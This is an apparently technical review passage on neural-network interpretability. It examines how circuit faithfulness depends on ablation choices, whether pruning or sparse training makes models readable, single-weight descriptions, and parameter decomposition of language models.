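The definition can also require larger circuits. In the earlier network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, the third unit is sufficient by itself, but only the set of all three units satisfies the definition. This seems right if we want to describe everything the network computed, but excessive if two parts always cancel and nothing else in the network uses them.

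The definition also doesn't rule out every false mechanism. In the network with units P and Q, the circuit containing only Q satisfies the definition, even though Q is inactive in the intact network. When P is fully on, it supplies the whole output. If we turn P down by half, Q supplies the missing half. The output never changes, so no adversary can find a fault. To discover that Q is inactive, we have to look at its activation in the intact network.

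### Checking a circuit against the intact model

Comparing activations directly tests the fourth premise. If a node responds to different inputs in the circuit and in the full model, it isn't doing the same work in both. The comparison takes little compute, because it only requires running both on the same prompts, and it revealed several of the problems that Drori found.

To check whether circuits leave out important nodes, Drori ablated each of the full model's nodes separately and counted how many of the 20 with the largest effects were in the circuit. Every circuit did poorly, but the missing nodes were often active on most inputs, in ways that were hard to interpret. Drori suspects that they mainly keep the model's activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. If so, it may be reasonable to leave them out of an explanation of a particular decision.

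Running the search on a nonsense task gives a baseline for what it can build. In Zhang's relabelling test, the circuits followed the false rule even on new images. When Zhang assigned labels at random instead, accuracy on new images was 52.5%, close to chance. The search had therefore built a mechanism for the false rule rather than memorising individual images.

Zhang's remedy of training the search on the full model's decisions isn't enough if two rules agree on all the training inputs, as they did in Drori's prompts with names of opposite genders. A good test therefore requires researchers to think of the plausible rules first and then include inputs on which those rules disagree.

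A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations throughout a model with those from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. In early experiments, even one of its conditions was much harder to meet than their usual test, which uses average activations. They argue that the loss of faithfulness from using averages isn't too serious.

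### How the choice of ablation changes the result

Even without LayerNorm or cancelling errors, a circuit's measured fidelity depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. In its original evaluation, the best-known circuit for the John-and-Mary task recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's lead for the right name. Miller and colleagues evaluated the same circuit in several other reasonable ways and got results from below 0% to above 100%.

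Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score. Replacing activations with those from other prompts, rather than with averages, lowered it. Ablating components at every position in the sentence also lowered it, compared with ablating them only at the positions where the circuit doesn't include them. The score even rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. If we average the leads first, the circuit recovers 3.5 out of 4.1, or 85%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 500%, which average nearly 290%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit too. On a few prompts the figure reached tens of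 thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because very high and very low results offset each other, so its average score is weak evidence about any one decision.

Recent circuits are no less sensitive to the replacement values. The circuits in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) were found using activations from altered prompts as replacements. When the researchers used averages instead, two of the circuits for a task about Python documentation got nothing right, while a third still scored 0.92. Sensitivity seems to grow with the share of edges removed, so the smallest circuits, which would make the shortest explanations, may also depend most on the replacement values.

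The choice of replacement activations can also create an apparent finding. Makou and colleagues found circuits for words of a given frequency. When the replacements came from other prompts, these circuits did slightly better on words of that frequency in all five models, which looks like specialisation. With zero ablation, the advantage disappeared, and in two models it reversed. With averages, it wasn't statistically significant in any model. They conclude that the advantage came from the replacement activations and not from the circuits.

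The result of Zhang's comparison of pruned and unpruned models also depended on what replaced the removed nodes. With average activations, circuits in a model with 90% of its weights removed were 1.46 percentage points larger than those in the original model. With activations from other images, the difference was 0.18 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A high score under one kind of ablation may not mean that the selected parts are important. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compares ways of choosing attention heads in language models that researchers are adapting to less common languages. In one model, keeping one set of heads and zeroing all the others preserved accuracy best on several languages, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the heads in the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that other heads could do the same job as the selected ones, or that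 zeroing the rest removed heads that had been interfering.

Some of these choices have no correct answer, because different ablations test different tasks. Miller and colleagues show this with a small transformer compiled from a short program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every text of the same length. If we replace that edge's signal with its value from another text, nothing changes, so the edge seems unnecessary. If we replace it with zero, the model loses track of position and fails.

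Three search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model and one other. The methods had used activations from other inputs for ablation, but researchers had compared their results with the circuit needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both and applied all three methods to edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

In the John-and-Mary task, mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, while zero ablation removes it. Explaining why the network ranked "Mary" above "the" therefore requires a different ablation from explaining why it ranked "Mary" above "John".

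## Whether people can read sparse connections

The argument's fifth premise is that people can read what the connections do. A set of connections can be sufficient, necessary and faithful but still too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers were working on this problem long before they searched language models for circuits, and many hoped that a network with fewer connections would be easier to read.

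### Rules from small networks

Early researchers wanted to turn trained networks into if-then rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the subject, the earliest from 1988. One common approach is to find combinations of inputs that switch each unit on, write each combination as a rule, and link the rules into chains from the inputs to the output neurons.

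Suppose a unit has three on-or-off inputs with weights 3, 2 and 2, and it switches on when their weighted sum exceeds 3.5. The unit therefore follows the rule "at least two of the three inputs are on", which is easier to understand than the weights. But the number of possible input combinations doubles with every extra input. A unit that reads all 784 pixels of a digit image has 2^784 combinations, a number with 237 digits, even if every pixel is either black or white. Some researchers therefore pruned a network before they extracted rules from it.

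In *Optimization of Neural Network*, Bulín (2017) tested how readable a network can become through pruning. Bulín scored each connection by how much its weight had changed during training, removed the lowest-scoring 75%, and retrained the rest. If accuracy fell below a target, the program put the connections back and tried a smaller share. It stopped when the network couldn't lose even its lowest-scoring connection and still meet the target.

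This worked well on small problems. One network had four on-or-off inputs, and its output had to be on when the first two inputs were both on (the rule) or when all four were off (the exception). In 97 of 100 runs, one hidden unit handled the rule and the other handled the exception.

Another network had to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones using seven features. In 46 of 100 runs, pruning left only the length of the car and the shape of the load. The rule is then easy to state. A train is eastbound if it has a long car and a triangular load. In another 32 runs, pruning left one of two different sets of three features, which also separate the trains. So even here, different runs gave different readable answers.

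Bulín knew the solutions to these problems in advance, so the results show that pruning can uncover a simple structure, but not that someone who didn't already know the structure could find it. The digit classifier with 15,880 connections is a harder test. Pruning cut it to 1,259 connections and 465 pixels while keeping its accuracy at 97%. But each remaining pixel affected more than one digit, and the hidden units still had more than 50 inputs each on average, when even 50 on-or-off inputs have over a million billion combinations.

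Bulín made a digit network simple enough to trace by eye, with 38 connections and 20 pixels, by lowering the required accuracy to 50%. A larger network, which recognised 40 speech sounds, still had 1,344 connections after Bulín let its accuracy fall from 64% to 50%.

A path from a pixel to a digit shows that the pixel can affect that digit's score, but not whether it raises or lowers the score. Bulín therefore multiplied the weights along each path, dividing each weight by the size of the receiving unit's bias, and added up the results. The total resembles Olden's score and shares its weakness of counting paths through inactive units.

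El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most rule-extraction methods were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. They also question the unit-by-unit approach's assumption that each hidden unit acts like an on-or-off variable and stands for a meaningful concept. When concepts share units, as in superposition, a rule about one unit may be correct but meaningless to a reader.

For deep networks, they recommend methods that ignore the connections and fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the network's inputs and outputs. The resulting rules may predict decisions well, but any network with the same outputs would get the same rules, even if its connections were very different. We therefore can't use these methods to learn whether people can read connections.

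### Pruning large networks after training

Pruning might still make a large network somewhat easier to understand by removing connections it doesn't need. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this on ResNet-50 in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*. They pruned the network in steps, each time removing the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, resetting the others to their values from early in training, and retraining.

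To measure readability, the researchers used photographs in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures and objects. They counted a unit as interpretable if the regions that activated it most strongly overlapped with the regions labelled with some concept, and the overlap was more than 5% of their combined area. This is a lenient standard.

Pruning barely changed the number of interpretable units among the 2,048 examined until only 16.8% of the weights remained. Further pruning reduced both that number and the network's accuracy. After 89% of the weights were removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of these responded to the same concept as before. So a little over half of the original interpretable units still responded to the same concept.

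von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, reached a similar result with GoogLeNet, another image classifier. Their score estimates how easily someone who has seen images that activate a unit strongly and weakly could predict its response to new images. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, which wasn't significant.

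The same study gives a reason to distrust such scores. Networks that von Rad and Seuffert pruned but didn't retrain could score highly even when their accuracy was about 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A unit that responds to red is easy to predict, whether or not it helps the network recognise anything. The output neurons scored poorly, and in three pruned networks their scores had no significant correlation with how accurately the network recognised their classes.

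Zhang compared class circuits in the original DeiT-III and in pruned versions to find out whether pruning makes decisions easier to follow. Restoring the weights in these circuits had repaired most of the damage that pruning did to a class, so a circuit's size is a reasonable measure of how much a reader would have to understand. Zhang also measured how neatly the weights divide into groups, because a network of separate modules might be easier to read one module at a time.

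For this second measure, a program splits the units of each MLP into groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. It then adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leads outside the group. For two groups that each have 20% of their weight leading outside, the total is 0.4. The program repeats this on copies with shuffled weights. The modularity gap is the copies' average total minus the original's, so a larger gap means more modular weights. If the copies in this example average 1.0, the gap is 0.6.

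The table compares the original model with two versions that Zhang pruned with Wanda and retrained. The third column gives the average size of a class circuit at a fidelity that Zhang kept the same for every model. The fourth gives the number of nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits, as a share of the average circuit's size. The last gives the share of the model's remaining weights that feed into a circuit.

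| Weights removed | Modularity gap | Circuit size (share of nodes) | Shared nodes, relative to circuit size | Circuit's share of remaining weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 15.0% | 17.7% | 22.8% |
| 70% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 18.4% | 24.2% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 19.7% | 24.9% |

The weights became much more modular, but the circuits didn't get smaller or share fewer nodes. Two other pruned versions, which were trained to imitate the original instead of learning from labels, had circuits of 15.6% and 15.9%. In each of the four pruned versions, only 30 to 35 of the 100 classes had a smaller circuit than in the original.

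Pruning would leave a reader with fewer connections to look at but no fewer nodes to interpret, and an average circuit has about 11,000 nodes. The circuits had about a third as many weights after 70% pruning and a ninth as many after 90%, but pruning had removed weights everywhere, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights didn't fall.

The modularity result is also weaker than it looks. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap for 70% pruning was 0.33 instead of 0.54. Most of the added modularity therefore came from which weights were missing, rather than from how the values of the surviving weights were arranged.

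Some of the changes seen after pruning came from retraining. In a separate comparison, retraining without pruning enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning 70% of the weights added another 0.58. Differences this small can depend on how the circuits are found, so it is safer to conclude only that pruning didn't make the circuits smaller. Zhang found no clear decrease in any of the other settings tested or in a second model, DeiT-B.

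Retraining affected single neurons more than pruning did. Zhang measured how well the neurons that matter most to a class distinguish its images from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 after retraining alone, and 0.791 after pruning 70% of the weights and retraining. Someone who compared only the original and pruned models would wrongly attribute the drop to pruning instead of retraining.

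One kind of explanation is a map of the pixels that mattered most to a decision. Pruning made these maps less informative, even though they scored better on a common test. The test deletes pixels in the map's order and checks how quickly the model loses confidence, and a faster loss normally counts in the map's favour. Pruned models did lose confidence faster, but they also lost it faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, so the models had become more fragile. After 90% pruning, the map's advantage over a random order had shrunk from 0.18 to 0.01.

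### Training with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues got much smaller circuits by making language models sparse during training. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with a dense model and, over roughly the first half of training, reduced the number of weights they kept. A weight at zero could return if a later step made it large enough, so training determined both which connections the model used and their strengths.

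In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. This discourages representations that spread a concept over many entries. Gao and colleagues also set about three-quarters of the activations at each node location to zero.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks about Python code, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right continuation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code.

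Zhang's results are a reason for some caution about this figure. An edge here is a single nonzero weight, so a sparse model's circuit would have fewer edges than a dense model's even if both had the same number of nodes. But a circuit's absolute size matters more to someone reading it than the ratio does, and some of these circuits are small enough to describe in full.

#### Closing a string

The clearest example is a circuit that decides how to close a piece of quoted text. If a string in the code opens with a double quotation mark, it must also end with one, and likewise for single marks. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

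1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. A positive signal favours a double closing mark, and a negative signal favours a single one.

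This is close to the kind of explanation we would expect if the original argument were right. We can name a few connections, say what signal each one carries, and see why one output neuron has a higher value than the other. The head's query, which helps determine which tokens the head attends to, seemed to be the same for every input. Gao and colleagues tested this by holding the query constant. This raised the model's overall loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did.

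The description covers what these parts do for this task. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the model. Some of the nodes also have a clear meaning on ordinary code. One is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings, and close to zero elsewhere. But Gao and colleagues chose that node as a good example, and not all the nodes are as consistent.

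#### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. An attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head averages this signal over all the preceding tokens to measure how deeply the brackets are nested. A second head compares the average with a fixed threshold and favours the double bracket only if the average is high enough.

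Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list has an average of 1/10 = 0.1, and a nested list has 2/10 = 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But after 40 tokens, the nested list's average is 2/40 = 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model should close it as if it were a simple list.

Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and found that the model fails on long nested lists as the averaged signal falls. They also caused the opposite error. When they put a comment with unmatched opening brackets before a simple list, the average rose and the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one.

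The researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on new kinds of input, which is better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram. The failure on long lists also occurred in the whole model, with nothing removed, so Drori's worry that a search can find a mechanism the model doesn't use is much weaker here. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too, so the weakness isn't limited to sparse models.

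The circuit also shows why older methods of extracting rules would work poorly. One of its nodes has three meaningful levels, for text outside any list, inside a simple list and inside a nested list. Treating this node as either on or off would lose information that the model uses.

#### How far this reading goes

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, then interpreted them in detail. Each took a researcher about a day of work, including removing unnecessary nodes by hand. In the bracket counter, they also removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, though they think it was harmless here.

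The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from there.

Ideally, a reader could work out what a circuit does from its connections, without first choosing a task. The researchers judged how likely this was by counting all the edges attached to each circuit's main parts.

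| Circuit | Edges attached to its main parts | Could someone trace it without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41 | They are optimistic |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | It may be difficult |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description | It would probably be difficult |

Even in a model with very few connections, people mostly read a circuit by starting with a behaviour and looking for its cause. This matters less for explaining a known decision than for finding out everything a model can do. For harder tasks, though, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other roles.

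Gao and colleagues estimate that these models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense matrices. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. Making a model sparser made it worse at predicting code. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved both prediction and readability.

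A sparse model might still help people read a dense one. In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, together with maps that translate activations between the two. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's signal for the quote type from "double" to "single". When they translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some information in corresponding ways, but the translation doesn't make the dense model's own connections readable.

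#### Why training and pruning may differ

According to Zhang, the results differ because training can organise a computation around having few connections, while pruning removes connections from a computation that dense training has already organised. In a dense model, a concept may be spread over hundreds of units. Pruning removes some of the connections between those units, but a reader still has to interpret all the units. Training with few connections favours representing the concept in one place.

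Wanda and magnitude pruning also do nothing to favour connections that serve one class over those that serve many.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Gao and colleagues studied language models on tasks with two possible answers and measured circuits by counting edges. Zhang studied image classifiers with 1,000 classes and counted nodes instead. Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, which would remove most of these differences.

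### Describing one weight at a time

Another way to test readability is to pick a single weight and check whether a short description can capture when it matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated this test in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They studied one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

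They sampled nonzero weights from the models' MLPs and processed each one as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text, and measure how much its predictions change at each token.
2. Collect the places that account for 90% of the total change, with up to eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Show these to another language model and ask for a short Python function that identifies such places, along with a one-line description. Repeat this to get about 100 candidates.
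4. Score every candidate and keep the best.

A good description should cover the places where the weight matters and leave out those where it doesn't. To test both, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only at certain tokens. If L is a model's loss, then

recovery = 1 − (L_inside − L_intact) / (L_removed − L_intact)

inverse = 1 − (L_outside − L_intact) / (L_removed − L_intact)

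L_inside is the loss with the weight restored only where the description applies, and L_outside is the loss with the weight restored only where the description does not apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the loss only to 2.008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, so it is 0.8.

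To pass, a description had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens. Without the limit on tokens, the description "every token" would get a perfect score, because restoring the weight everywhere recovers the whole effect and restoring it nowhere recovers none.

The table shows the percentage of sampled weights that had a passing description. The strictest test used ten new samples of text. A weight counted only if its average score was high enough and reliably better than a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

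| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, but none of the three measures produces those figures. The strictest measure gives 9.6% to 15.0%, which seems the best estimate of the share of weights that have a dependable description.

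Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The sparse model had about six times as many weights with a dependable description, partly because single weights in the sparse models often have larger effects, which are easier to measure and describe. Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the strictest test.

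The ranking of the four models stayed the same when the researchers used different language models to write the descriptions, but the percentages changed by up to 30 points. Stronger language models produced higher percentages, so the figures depend partly on which language model writes the descriptions. The experiment measured whether a short description predicts a weight's effects, not whether a person can use the description to understand a decision.

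Some descriptions are very clear. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the words "import" and "from", with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. Another neuron seems to detect numbers, but it has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. Examining the weights can therefore reveal distinctions that can't be seen in the neuron's activation.

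Descriptions of other weights need more context. One weight in the string-closing circuit helps stop the model from closing a string too early. A description that could refer only to the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the description could also refer to the eight preceding tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

The true share of describable weights may be higher than the table shows, because the Python functions could test for nearby tokens but not for meanings such as "this phrase refers to a person". However, the method removes only one weight at a time, so it can miss what a weight does if other connections make up for its loss.

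Even a perfect description of when a weight matters leaves out what it computes. For example, we could know that a weight matters at "import" and "from" without knowing which next tokens it makes more likely or how its signal reaches them. To explain why the model chose one token over another, we would still have to follow that signal through the later layers to the logits, as Gao and colleagues did by hand for the closing quotation mark.

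## Whether the single weight is the right unit

Very few of the single weights that researchers sampled from dense models had a dependable short description. We should expect this result if the argument's sixth premise is false and the single weight is the wrong unit, even in a model whose computation has simple parts.

### What a single weight connects

Many of a transformer's weights can change without affecting anything the model does. An attention head calculates how much one token draws on another from two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. If the query is (3, 4) and the key is (1, 0), the total is 3. If we change the weights so that both lists rotate by 90 degrees, they become (−4, 3) and (0, 1), and the total is still 3.

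In GPT-2 small, we could change a head's weights to rotate all its queries and keys together by any angle, and the model would still give the same output for every text. Nearly all the head's query and key weights would change, so a ranking of them would change too.

The neurons inside an MLP are different, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. If we rotated their activations, the nonlinearity would produce different results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by looking for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that choose between singular and plural verbs. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the entries of the MLPs' outputs, which no nonlinearity acts on separately.

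A weight from an MLP neuron to the residual stream connects a fairly natural unit to a coordinate that, in a dense model, is largely arbitrary. Under superposition, even the neuron may represent several features.

### A matrix with two roles

Parameter decomposition looks for parts of a weight matrix that don't follow its rows and columns. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs:

- y₁ = 3x₁ − x₂
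- y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂

Suppose also that the layer only ever receives two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), which stand for different features. For (1, 1) the outputs are 2 and 4, so y₂ wins. For (1, −1) they are 4 and −2, so y₁ wins. We can split the four weights into two pieces, P and Q:

| Connection | Weight | Part in P | Part in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → y₁ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ → y₁ | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| x₁ → y₂ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
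| x₂ → y₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each piece is rank-one, meaning it computes a single number from the inputs and multiplies a fixed list by that number. P multiplies (1, 2) by x₁ + x₂, and Q multiplies (2, −1) by x₁ − x₂. P produces the whole output on the input (1, 1) and Q produces the whole output on (1, −1), because the other piece produces zero in each case.

The layer has two separate roles, but every weight belongs to both. If we keep only the two largest weights, the outputs for (1, 1) tie at 3, whereas removing Q instead leaves them unchanged.

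There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into rank-one pieces. P and Q are a better choice here than a split by column, because each input needs only one of them. If we split by column, with one piece for x₁ and another for x₂, both inputs would need both pieces.

### How to find the pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues apply this idea to a whole language model. They write each weight matrix as

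W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

where V_c determines the number that piece c computes, U_c is the list it multiplies, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. The decomposition should meet four requirements:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights, so Δ should be tiny.
2. The model needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.
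3. Any set of pieces that includes the needed ones is enough to reproduce the output.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

A second network estimates how much the model needs each piece at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and let the second network estimate every g.
2. Multiply each piece by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays fully on, while a piece with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full.
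3. Choose the values of r at random, and also let an adversary choose them to push the output as far as possible from the original.
4. Measure the KL divergence from the original output in both cases, and adjust the pieces and the second network to reduce it.

In the small example, P has g = 1 and Q has g = 0 on the input (1, 1). Q contributes zero at any strength, so the adversary can't change the output.

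Further penalties keep the values of g low and discourage pieces with several roles. One of them is proportional to s log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of tokens at which a piece is needed. This expression is about 25.4 for one piece needed at eight tokens, but totals about 18.6 for two pieces needed at four tokens each. Splitting a piece with two unrelated roles therefore lowers the penalty.

The method has two predecessors. Attribution-based parameter decomposition used pieces that each took as much memory as the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition replaced these with rank-one pieces and tested them with random masks. Researchers used both mainly to study toy models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model without the adversary, they could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

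Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, the second network has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. We can check its estimates by ablation, so this isn't a fatal objection. But nobody has explained how the second network estimates which pieces matter on which input.

### How well the pieces reproduce the model

The researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, then decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention layers and MLPs into pieces. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available. At a typical token, the model needed 205 of the pieces in use, or 2.1%.

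Each piece contains many numbers, though. In this model, an attention piece has 1,536 and an MLP piece has 3,840. So 205 pieces contain at least 300,000 numbers, compared with about 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices.

The table shows the model's loss on new text when it runs on the pieces without Δ. The last column shows how far into training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

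| Pieces in use | Loss | Point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

With only the needed pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. An adversary that adjusts the unneeded pieces can do much more damage. Given 20 steps, it produced a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83. Given 160 steps, it produced one of 25.3, so the third requirement holds only against a weak adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, but expect the method can do substantially better.

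They also compared the pieces with transcoders, which are networks with many rarely active units, trained to imitate a model's MLPs. With all four MLPs replaced at once, the pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But transcoders normally learn to match each MLP's output, while the pieces learn to match the output of the whole model. When the researchers trained the transcoders to match the whole model's output too, the pieces no longer did better. One set of transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the pieces.

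Those transcoders worked well only when each one received activations from the intact model, as in training. When the activations already contained errors from earlier replacements, transcoders of this kind raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. The pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition. A transcoder can apparently match a model's output without copying what each MLP does, and circuit searches have the same problem.

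The pieces also extend across the usual parts of a transformer. In this model, one query piece and one key piece, each spread over several heads, produce much of the attention to the preceding token, which researchers often attribute to a single head. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

However, the decomposition is not unique. The researchers ran the method from several starting points and compared each piece with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means that two pieces point in the same direction, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. The researchers suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions. If so, the third premise, uniqueness, is no better supported for these pieces than it was for edges.

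### Why the model predicts "her" and ">"

After "The princess lost", the 67-million-weight model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the pieces behind this prediction with an ordinary search, which turns off everything it doesn't select. It kept six pieces, which form two paths:

- Four pieces carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost".
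- Two pieces respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

The paths seem to explain different comparisons. When the researchers took the original model and removed the piece that delivers the female signal, the top prediction changed to "his", so that path helps explain why the model ranked "her" above "his". The verb path favours pronouns in general, so it is a better candidate for explaining why the model ranked "her" above a word such as "the".

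This short, readable answer leaves out most of the computation. With only the six pieces on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above its value in the full model. When an adversary chose the strengths of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the main paths through these 150 pieces and don't claim to understand the rest.

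For "The prince lost", the search with an adversary kept 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the princess circuit at the same positions. The ordinary search again found six pieces. When the researchers ran the princess sentence through those six pieces, the model predicted "his", which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns.

The other case is the text "< u , v", which the model should continue with ">", and it gives that token a probability of 0.547. Two MLP pieces contribute most directly to this prediction. Removing one from the original model lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then ranked other closing marks, such as ")", above ">". So these pieces help to select the kind of bracket, while other parts of the model detect that something needs closing.

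This example also shows how an ordinary ablation can hide a part's importance. The search with an adversary found a circuit of 158 pieces, some of which carry the output of the second attention layer. The researchers removed those pieces in three settings:

| Setting | Probability of ">" after removal |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.015 |
| Circuit, with everything else off | about 1.000 |
| Circuit, with an adversary controlling everything else | 0.021 |

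Turning everything else off makes the attention pieces look irrelevant, although the original model clearly depends on them. With the adversary, the result is close to the original model's behavior.

These case studies still don't give the full algorithm. They use gradients to estimate how strongly one piece influences another on a particular input, but they don't describe how the pieces combine inside the nonlinear units. The method also has no general measure of whether a piece is simple, and nobody has yet decomposed a large language model with it.

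### Sparse factors of trained weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, describe a much cheaper way to get rank-one pieces. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, that contain many zeros. Piece i reads from a few inputs through column i of A and writes to a few outputs through row i of B. With a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries, the method minimises the average of

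‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is a list of activations from a sample of text. It improves A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and repeats. The pieces are the same for every input, so no second network has to select them.

Yan and colleagues factored one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, allowing the factors half as many nonzero entries as the original. Replacing the matrix with factors found using 16,384 tokens of text raised the model's loss by only 0.0009. Transcoders and a modified version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method needed two to four million tokens to do about as well. On four tasks, including the John-and-Mary task, circuits made of the sparse factors preserved the behaviour with fewer connections, and ablating fewer connections was enough to disrupt it.

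Some of that advantage is automatic, because this matrix's 768 sparse pieces average about 1,500 connections each, while a transcoder unit or an ordinary rank-one piece of the same matrix can have 3,840. Two exact but dense factorizations needed more connections than the sparse one, so the benefit comes from the zeros, not from factorizing itself. But a piece with 1,500 connections is still far too large to read the way Gao and colleagues read their nine-edge circuit for closing a string.

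Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once. The errors accumulated, and the loss rose to 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values brought it down to 3.44. The factorization and further training together used 21 million tokens. Yan and colleagues also trained a model of the same size with sparse weights from the start, and it reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens.

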